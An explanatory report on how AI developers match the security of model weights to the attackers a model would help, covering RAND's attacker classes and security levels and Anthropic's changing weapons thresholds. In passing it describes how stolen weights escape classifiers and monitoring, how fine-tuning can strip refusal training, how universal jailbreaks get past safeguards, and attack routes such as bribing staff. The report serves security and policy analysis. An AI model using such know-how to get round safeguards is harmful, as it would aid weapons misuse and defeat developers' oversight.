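# Matching the security of AI model weights to the actors a model would help

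## Model weights, uplift and the classes of attacker

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide how strongly to protect them from theft. Ordinary corporate security is cheap and stops amateurs. Protection from a foreign intelligence service can take years to build, and it slows down everyone who works behind it. Some developers choose between the two with a matching rule, which bases security on whom the model would help to do harm. If a model would let a lone individual build a weapon but would add little to what a government laboratory can already do, then under this rule the developer should guard it against individuals, criminals and terrorist groups, but need not guard it against governments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes a version of this rule in its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

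### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. A frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any in existence at the time, has terabytes of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the source of the scale of security levels described below. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would not have to pay. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). It also takes knowledge of the model's architecture, or how the weights fit together, which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights.

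Several protections apply when someone uses a model through the developer's website or programming interface. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, separate programs called classifiers screen the questions and answers, and staff and automated systems watch for patterns of abuse and can cut a customer off. The classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so they do not constrain a thief who takes only the weights. The model's tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove it. Anthropic expected fine-tuning to be so easy that a model with released weights might never pass its misuse tests. It also committed to measuring what its models could do without their safety training, because somebody might steal them.

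Openly released models give a rough indication of how hard it would be to monitor the use of a model after its weights were stolen. NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications and information policy, noted that use and misuse are harder to monitor when a model's weights are open than when people access it through an interface.

The developer also can't undo a theft. After a breach, a company can change its passwords and fix the hole, but it can't disable copies on other people's disks, and every copy works as well as the original. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A model's size may help a little. Large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA pointed out, and a legal demand to take the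 model down can go to the operator. This doesn't help if the thief owns the hardware and keeps quiet.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the increase in what an actor can achieve with a model, compared with the same actor without it. For a single task one can write it as a difference of two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the baseline tools and the model) − P(success with the baseline tools alone)

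The number means nothing until someone names the actor, the task and the baseline.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a second-year student with textbooks and a search engine succeeds one time in ten at making a harmless, well-documented compound. With a model that is good at laboratory chemistry and can explain why a step went wrong, the student succeeds five times in ten. A chemist with twenty years at the bench succeeds nine times in ten unaided and slightly more often with the model. Access to the same weights raises the student's success rate by forty percentage points and the chemist's by almost nothing. If the task is instead to design a compound that nobody has made before, the student probably fails with or without the model, while the chemist, who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, may gain a lot. It is therefore risky to say that experts get little from a model without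 specifying the task.

The baseline also changes. In its misuse tests, Anthropic asked whether a model greatly increased someone's ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". If a free model on the internet can give our student the same explanations, stealing a closely guarded one adds almost nothing, even though the guarded model is as capable as before. A high score on a biology exam is therefore not enough to establish uplift, because it measures what the model knows without showing how much the model would help a particular actor beyond the tools already available.

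### If a capability, then a safeguard

Developers turn judgments like these into rules in their safety policies. In announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original idea as conditional commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023, and the company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

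The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer fixes in advance. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to tighten its safeguards unless it could show that a model fell sufficiently short of the threshold. Anthropic later reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too.

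The "then" half consists of two kinds of safeguard, and most of the argument about the matching rule depends on distinguishing them. Deployment safeguards, which include the refusals, classifiers and monitoring described above, act on people who use the model through the developer. Security safeguards act on people who try to take the weights, through measures such as encryption, access controls, guards at the data centre and checks on staff. A threshold can call for one kind without the other, but deployment safeguards only work while the developer holds the only copy of the weights, because someone who steals them can run the model without those safeguards.

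The security half of a policy needs a way to state how much protection is enough. RAND observed in 2024 that developers often defined their safety tiers by the attackers they meant to stop, but had not yet set out concrete plans for the security measures. RAND built its scale partly to fill that gap.

### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND reviewed the literature on real attacks and interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to protect against each class, SL1 to SL5. The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

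| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical members | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones making untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
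| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
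| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The rows classify operations rather than organisations, so the same group can appear in more than one class. A good hacker group belongs in OC2 when it scatters low-priority attacks and in OC3 when it spends months on one victim. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. The class of attack a developer faces from a country therefore depends on both the country's capability and how badly it wants that particular model.

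The scale ranks attackers by their money, people, time, skill and access, not by whether they are states. RAND told readers to treat the title of each class as illustrative and to follow the definition where the two differ. A private group with enough money and talent could in principle be in the same class as an intelligence agency. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this by putting about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing in the same group as the state programmes that would target Anthropic specifically. However, the definitions of OC4 and OC5 include access to state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications, and it is hard to see how a private group could get those unless a government provided them.

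OC3 is an odd mixture for a different reason. It groups crime syndicates with employees who hold a grudge, and such an employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already works inside the company. RAND put them in one class because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

RAND listed 38 ways of getting closer to the weights and had experts score each class's chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (over 80 percent). OC3 attackers scored 4 for bribing staff and 4 for finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. They scored 1 for getting their own candidate into a job at the company, compared with 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. RAND counted eight routes that are probably closed to the lower three classes and open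 to OC4 or OC5, and these are a large part of why SL4 costs so much more than SL3.

### The levels that answer them

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice done thoroughly, such as multifactor login, prompt software updates, and keeping weights on servers and never on laptops. They don't address threats from the company's own employees, and RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3 the developer cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and requires the rest to use the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

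At SL4 the developer builds limits into hardware at the critical points instead of trusting software. One limit caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The file is so large that even at one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out, which gives somebody a chance to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, and others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

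SL5 requires a network completely cut off from the rest of the world, except in production use, and eight independent layers of security, compared with two for SL3 and four for SL4. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. SL5 is also defined more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most OC4 operations, but one could only plausibly claim that an SL5 system can thwart most OC5 operations.

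The lower end of the scale seems reliable, since the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed widely about the upper end. Some believed that SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The matching rule matters most at this upper end, because the expensive decision is whether to go beyond SL3.

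Later work has extended the scale without replacing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes, relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight security level"), and added a parallel set for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for the top level that data centres would still have to implement. It takes the term SL5 from RAND. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that over 50 participants are working towards such a standard, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip providers.

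None of this determines which level a developer should pick. RAND was explicit that its levels do not imply what security outcome anyone needs, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues framed their own levels as describing what it would probably take to protect a given asset from a given adversary. The developer still has to choose the adversary. It could choose whoever is most likely to try to steal the weights, or whoever could do the most damage with them. Under the matching rule, it chooses only those whom the model would meaningfully help.

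## How Anthropic paired weapons thresholds with attackers

Anthropic set out which attackers it would defend against in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised at least eight times since September 2023. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the policy paired two weapons thresholds with levels of security. If a model could help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the policy called for protection against mostly non-state thieves. If a model could help a state's weapons programme, the policy called for stronger protection. Anthropic built the defences for the lower threshold but never specified those for the upper one, which it stopped committing to in 2026.

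### From lists of controls to lists of attackers

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level covered both a class of models and the safeguards for that class, which Anthropic wrote out as specific controls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The post gives the writers' own views, not GovAI's. The policy had a narrow exception for competitive pressure. Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

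Version 2.0, of October 2024, separated the two halves of the rule. A capability threshold now determined when Anthropic had to upgrade its safeguards, and "ASL" referred only to the safeguards themselves. Anthropic also replaced most of its lists of controls with required outcomes, stating how well protected the weights had to be but leaving itself free to choose the means. Such a requirement is meaningless unless it specifies the attacker, because weights that are safe from a teenager may not be safe from a spy agency. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope" for ASL-3 security.

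The October 2024 rewrite also included an early use of the matching rule, for models at the lowest level. Anthropic had promised to protect these models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. It dropped the promise because, it said, models at that level had not reached any potentially harmful threshold. By this reasoning, there is little point in guarding against copying if a copy wouldn't help anyone do great harm.

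### What the two weapons thresholds measured

The lower threshold, CBRN-3, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic background was an undergraduate STEM degree. Anthropic required more protection at this threshold because a model with this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and because there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". The increase could be large because many more people have a science degree than can build a biological weapon.

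In an appendix, Anthropic made the comparison more exact. It imagines an attacker who has funding and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start, and compares what this person could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources".

Because the baseline is fixed at the internet of 2023, a guarded model that adds nothing to the free models of 2026 may still add a lot to that baseline, and so cross CBRN-3. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and explained that it wanted to understand how much risk the current generation of models was creating. The fixed baseline leads to more protection than a moving one would, but it also means that a model can cross CBRN-3 even if stealing it would make no one more dangerous.

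The policy was less clear about what the attacker has to do. Its main table refers to help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while its appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that could teach someone to grow a pathogen but not to release it would cross the threshold under the appendix's wording but arguably not under the table's. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Keeping the list secret makes sense because attackers could learn from it what to ask for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where the threshold is.

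Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March of that year, introduced the upper threshold, CBRN-4. A model would reach it if it could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs", which Anthropic assumed would have relevant expert teams. The model could do this by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under the narrower working definition in version 2.2, the model would have to enable "a team of people with skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

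The definition of CBRN-4 doesn't fit the threshold it was meant to define. The threshold is about states, but the definition describes a few people who have just finished doctorates in biology, and a company, a sect or a rich individual could hire them. The definition covers only biological weapons, while the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The definition also tests whether a model can bring a middling team close to the best, so it would miss any help the model gave a government that already has a world-class team. CBRN-4 as defined therefore gave Anthropic no measure of what the strongest states would gain from a model, and those states are the most likely to be able to steal weights from a well-defended company.

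### The attackers in and out of scope

A model that crossed CBRN-3, or that Anthropic could not show to be well short of it, needed both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The table below rearranges version 2.2's lists of the attackers Anthropic had in mind. An "attack chain" is a series of weaknesses that an intruder exploits one after another.

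| | In scope for ASL-3 security | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| States | State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with novel attack chains or through a compromised insider |
| Private groups | Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attack chains using zero-days |
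| Employees | Those without access to the systems that process model weights | From May 2025, those who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

In the executive summary of the same policy, Anthropic described ASL-3 as protection against "non-state attackers". This is only an approximation, because the table puts some state attackers and some private groups in scope and others out of scope. An intelligence agency that sends the same malicious email to ten thousand companies, including Anthropic, is in scope. The same agency is out of scope if it spends six months developing a way into Anthropic's systems in particular. RAND's scale also ranks operations rather than organisations, and most of the private groups that Anthropic put in scope resemble RAND's third class of attacker, OC3. Anthropic cited the RAND report as guidance to align with "where appropriate",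 but it did not equate ASL-3 with any of RAND's security levels.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report Anthropic published when it first applied ASL-3, drew the line more bluntly. It put out of scope both "nation-state attackers" and actors at the level of an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time. It still counted "undifferentiated" attacks by state-sponsored groups as in scope, so Anthropic probably meant the same line as in the policy. But an outsider could stretch or shrink the category "advanced persistent threat" more easily than "about ten" private groups, which is a small, closed set.

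Anthropic excluded these attackers because further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This reasoning follows the matching rule, since Anthropic argued that a state would gain little from stealing the weights. It did not argue that states would not try to steal them, or that stopping states would cost too much.

The sentence is also a forecast. "Further testing" refers to a follow-up assessment that Anthropic had to carry out in parallel with the upgrade to ASL-3. Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough from any threshold for which ASL-3 would be inadequate, which for weapons meant CBRN-4. As with CBRN-3, the burden of proof was on Anthropic. If it could not meet that burden, it would no longer have grounds for excluding state attackers, and the model would need the next standard up.

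From October 2024 to March 2025, however, the policy contained the exclusion but no CBRN-4 threshold to test against. It did commit Anthropic to defining tests for the next level by the time it had developed models at the current one, but Anthropic dropped that commitment when it added CBRN-4. The exclusion also refers to the state's "ability to do harm", which covers any kind of harm, whereas the follow-up test for weapons measured only help with weapons, and its working definition only help with biological weapons. The test could therefore miss other ways a state might do harm with a stolen model.

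Under the old policy, if ASL-3 security wasn't ready when a model needed it, Anthropic could use interim measures of equal strength, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If it couldn't do that either, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater ability until the security was in place, although it could keep training without meeting the deployment standard. A high security standard that the company couldn't reach would therefore have stopped it from building its next model, which helps explain what later happened to the upper pairing.

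### Applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed CBRN-3. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic decided to prepare the protections in advance. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of those tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, but it reserved the right to return to the older protections if the new ones proved unnecessary.

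Anthropic upgraded its defences against ordinary thieves because it was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. For the upper threshold, it said it had determined that the model did not need ASL-4, so it left targeted state attacks out of scope.

The same report explains why stolen weights would matter to someone with a basic background. Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making such weapons takes knowledge and skill, often goes wrong, and frequently has one or more steps where people get stuck. A model would help most through repeated exchanges over a long period. Anthropic therefore did not design the ASL-3 deployment measures to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. It aimed its classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, at universal jailbreaks (prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's safeguards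 across many requests). A person who holds the weights does not need a jailbreak and can keep asking for as long as the work takes.

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, including one it considered unusual, a limit on the bandwidth available for data leaving the environments that hold the weights. RAND places limits of this kind, built into hardware, at SL4, because slow copying gives defenders time to notice a theft. Anthropic called its own version preliminary and said it expected that, over time, stealing the weights before being detected would become very difficult. It added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

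A second control requires two people. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get approval from someone else at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one employee's account would still need another person to agree.

Anthropic also took more conventional measures. Its computers run only approved software, changes to sensitive code need additional review, and decoys are used to catch intruders. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said the decoys would include fake model weights. Cloud partners that run the models must apply equivalent controls. Security and related staff made up 5.2 percent of the company, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need.

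Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work. Anthropic reported that auditors had reviewed an early design and that hired testers stage simulated attacks, but the activation report gives no results from those attacks. The company said that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks, so it did not have to show that the controls would stop them, but some of the controls would still hinder a state as well as a criminal. A bandwidth limit, for example, slows every thief to the same speed.

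### The ASL-4 standard that stayed empty

For CBRN-4, Anthropic has not published a comparable list of attackers, list of controls or criterion for success. In the table column that held the ASL-3 requirements, it wrote that it expected the threshold to require the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards and that it planned to add more information in a future update. Version 2.2 repeated the sentence unchanged. The only indication of what ASL-4 security would achieve was a remark in brackets in the table's row on AI research, which described it as protecting against theft "by state-level adversaries".

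Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and the levels beyond it undefined. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said that specifying safeguards for models several generations away had been difficult, and that it had hoped to define those levels once it better understood what such models could do. That is a fair reason not to write a detailed standard in 2023. By March 2025, though, Anthropic had a specific threshold and a specific adversary to go with it, and RAND had published a description of security against leading state-sponsored groups almost a year earlier.

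Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. As it approached CBRN-4, Anthropic would therefore have had to write the ASL-4 standard and meet it, or stop. It changed the policy in February 2026, before it had to do either.

### Version 3.0 and the move of SL4

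Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. These thresholds are also called CB-1 and CB-2. The policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

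CB-1 covers the same people as CBRN-3, individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, but adds that the weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 differs much more from its predecessor, CBRN-4, which depended mainly on who received the help. In February, CB-2 covered models able to significantly help "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 or other past disasters. This definition dropped the state programme and depended mainly on how much damage the weapon could do.

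As a result, the new thresholds no longer cover a model that lets a government's chemists produce a known nerve agent in half the time. CBRN-4 would have covered this help because it included "substantially accelerating existing processes". CB-1 does not cover it because the chemists are experts, and CB-2 does not because a known nerve agent is neither novel nor worse than a pandemic. A model that good at chemistry would probably still cross CB-1 through the help it could give to beginners, and so get ASL-3 protection, but the new thresholds would not account for the government's gain.

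The larger change was that Anthropic now listed its own plan for every threshold in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It wrote that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the recommendations. The table compares the commitments on theft before and after this change.

| Threshold | In force | Anthropic's own security commitment | Its recommendation for the industry |
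|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Until February 2026 | ASL-3 security | The same |
| CBRN-4 | March 2025 to February 2026 | ASL-4 security expected, contents unspecified | The same |
| CB-1 (non-novel weapons) | From February 2026 | ASL-3 protections, maintained or improved | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| CB-2 (novel weapons) | From February 2026 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use | Roughly RAND SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |

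The third-column entries for CB-1 and CB-2 are nearly identical. When a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend its protections to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying ways someone could make such a weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. None of this requires Anthropic to strengthen its security for the weights.

In the industry column for CB-2, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. According to Anthropic, this "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4", though the exact level depends on the strongest and most plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the recommendations. In the row on AI research, Anthropic explained that actors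 subject to such a regime would not have to count as threats to each other's weights. This is a new way of narrowing the list of adversaries. The 2025 policy excluded a state if the model wouldn't help it much, while the recommendations could exclude a state because it had accepted rules that Anthropic trusted, even if the model would help it a great deal.

The industry column for CB-1 is oddly mild by comparison. It mentions precautions against "opportunistic" theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates. That is close to ASL-2, the baseline standard that ASL-3 replaced, which had to stop "most opportunistic attackers". Anthropic's own commitment at CB-1 is therefore stricter than the measures it suggests to others. However, the recommendation calls for a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more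 likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't require those people to be the thieves, so the argument would fail if a state stole the weights and a small team ended up with a copy.

Version 3.0 no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope. It covers them only indirectly, by promising to maintain "our ASL-3 protections". Anthropic explained that it had found a specific list of controls for future levels of ability "overly rigid", and preferred to set out what sort of argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should cover. This continues the move from controls to outcomes that began in October 2024, and has the same advantage of leaving room for better methods. It also leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the argument, which for now is mostly Anthropic.

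SL4 could become an obligation again under commitments Anthropic added that depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of the recommendations, that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such strong arguments, it will match them or wait. But the policy defines "highly capable" by the ability to automate or dramatically speed up research, which in practice means AI research for now. A model that crossed CB-2 without reaching that level would trigger neither commitment. A weaker commitment would still apply. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

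### The revised threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic amended the policy in April 2026, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the February wording of CB-2. Anthropic changed that wording in version 3.3, on 26 May, and said the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the new wording, and its changelog records no further change to this threshold.

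A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. These weapons could have consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Under Anthropic's definition, a well-resourced team could use the model to carry out the whole process of designing, testing, formulating and spreading an agent. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people who recently finished doctorates at top international programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds.

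The May revision of CB-2 lowered the damage a weapon must be able to cause, from far beyond that of COVID-19 to the same scale. It also requires more help from the model, which in February had to help significantly and now has to stand in, over the whole process, for an expert the team could not otherwise do without. A model that took a capable team most of the way but left it stuck on how to spread the agent would arguably have crossed the February threshold but not the May one. The wording alone doesn't show whether the revision makes CB-2 stricter or looser overall, because that depends on which of these conditions a given model meets last.

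The new text is also closer to the old CBRN-4 than the February version was. In both the new text and the old CBRN-4, a model gives a team of recently qualified scientists what only world-class people could otherwise provide. But Anthropic no longer mentions states, and says it has in mind "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". That fixes one fault of the 2025 definition, which named states but described a team that anybody with money could assemble. The other fault remains, because the threshold still measures how much a model helps a middling team and so can't measure what it would add for a government that already employs the specialists.

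The revision did not change the security levels. Anthropic still commits to protection at least as strong as ASL-3, and the industry column still lists SL4.

### Anthropic's reasons and an outside assessment

Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations mainly because of a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build better defences while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

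Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests had not clearly shown whether models were past a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

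The argument from impossibility is weaker for the weapons thresholds than it looks. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty with RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible", but it recommends SL4 for novel weapons, one level lower, and RAND did not say this about SL4. SL4 may still be too slow or too expensive for a company in a race, which is the argument from collective action again. Anthropic did not estimate the cost of SL4 in its announcement.

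Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mostly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but became more positive on closer study. They stress that Anthropic weakened its promise of stronger protections but did not lower any already in place. They also point out that the old promises were less firm than many people believed. From version 2.0 onwards, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In their account, Anthropic has moved from a high standard that it could lower if others fell short to a lower standard that it will raise if others raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

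They report another justification for the change. When crossing a threshold triggers very costly safeguards or even a pause, the company that runs the tests has an incentive not to declare it crossed. Version 3.0 reduces that incentive because Anthropic can now say that a model has crossed CB-2 without having to reach SL4, but this also means the declaration has less effect.

On balance, Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and they worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic largely assesses itself. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which is supposed to discuss whether its models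 have crossed a threshold and whether it is meeting the recommended standard, but the policy requires outside review only under narrow conditions.

Work on defences against the best-resourced attackers continues. Anthropic's plan includes "moonshot" security research projects, which it lists under the threshold for automated research rather than under either weapons threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched these projects and set more detailed goals for them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of aims that it describes as "not hard commitments".

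## The matching rule set out as an argument

The matching rule combines two claims, and a person can accept one of them without accepting the other.

### Two claims in one rule

The inclusive claim is that a developer should protect the weights from everyone the model would meaningfully help. The exclusive claim is that the developer need not protect them from anyone else. Someone who accepts only the inclusive claim might guard a model against both terrorists and foreign governments, even if only the terrorists would learn anything from it.

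The inclusive claim is hard to dispute. If a stolen model would bring a terrorist group much closer to a biological weapon, the developer has an obvious reason to stop the group from stealing it. People disagree about how much the developer must spend on security, and what it should do if it can't afford enough. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept the aim of guarding weights against well-resourced teams but stopped promising to meet it on its own.

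The exclusive claim left states out of scope in 2025. If a model helps beginners, that is a reason to keep beginners out, but it has no bearing on whether a state should be able to take the weights, so excluding states needs separate support.

### The four premises

Anthropic stated only part of that support. For the exclusion to be justified, and for the lower tier of security to be enough, four things have to be true:

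1. **Capable actors gain little.** The states that could break through the lower tier already have the scientists and laboratories to make the weapons in question.
2. **The actors who gain are also the weaker thieves.** People who need a model's help to make a weapon are also worse at breaking into companies, so the lower tier stops them.
3. **The thief is the only one who uses the weights.** Nobody else gets a copy by purchase, gift, leak or a second theft.
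4. **The weapons capability is the only one that matters for the tier.** Nothing else the model can do would justify stronger protection.

Anthropic claimed that capable actors gain little, and its CBRN-4 threshold was supposed to test that. If the claim is false, the model also helps states, and the inclusive claim requires the developer to secure the weights against them.

The choice of the lower tier relies on actors who need the model's help also being poor at stealing it. A rich sect with no biologists might still be able to hire excellent hackers. The model would help such a sect a great deal, so the matching rule requires the developer to stop it, but security built for ordinary criminals might not. The same problem affects the ten or so private groups that Anthropic put out of scope along with the states. Excluding them is safe only if any private group good enough at hacking to be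 one of the ten is also good enough at weapons science to gain little from the model.

A developer that measures only the thief's gain is measuring the wrong thing if other people will also use the model. A government might steal a model, learn nothing from it, and still let it reach people who would learn a lot ("onward transfer"). Onward transfer also affects Anthropic's treatment of its own staff. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders (employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights) without arguing that they would gain little from the model. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who published the weights would give large numbers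 of people an unguarded model. The small number of employees who could steal the weights is reassuring only if they would keep the weights to themselves, or if so few would ever try that the chance is negligible.

The argument needs the last premise because one set of weights holds everything a model can do. A thief who steals a model for help with hacking also gets its help with biology. Anthropic partly recognised this. Its 2025 policy had separate thresholds for AI research, and the higher one required at least ASL-4 security. The policy's exclusion of states therefore depended on a weaker version of the premise, that a model below all the policy's other thresholds had no further ability worth guarding from a state.

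### The risk from each attacker

A formula makes it easier to see how the premises fit together. For an attacker *i*, over one year:

risk from *i* = *pᵢ* × (*oᵢ* + *tᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that attacker *i* steals the weights during the year, given the security in place. The term *oᵢ* is the expected extra harm from the attacker's own use of the model, and *tᵢ* is the expected extra harm from everyone who then receives the weights. "Extra" means compared with the same people without the model, as with uplift. Because a developer can't undo a theft, both harm terms have to cover every later year in which the model stays useful. Adding up the results for all attackers gives only a rough total, because two thieves might pass the same model to the same people, and the sum would count that harm twice.

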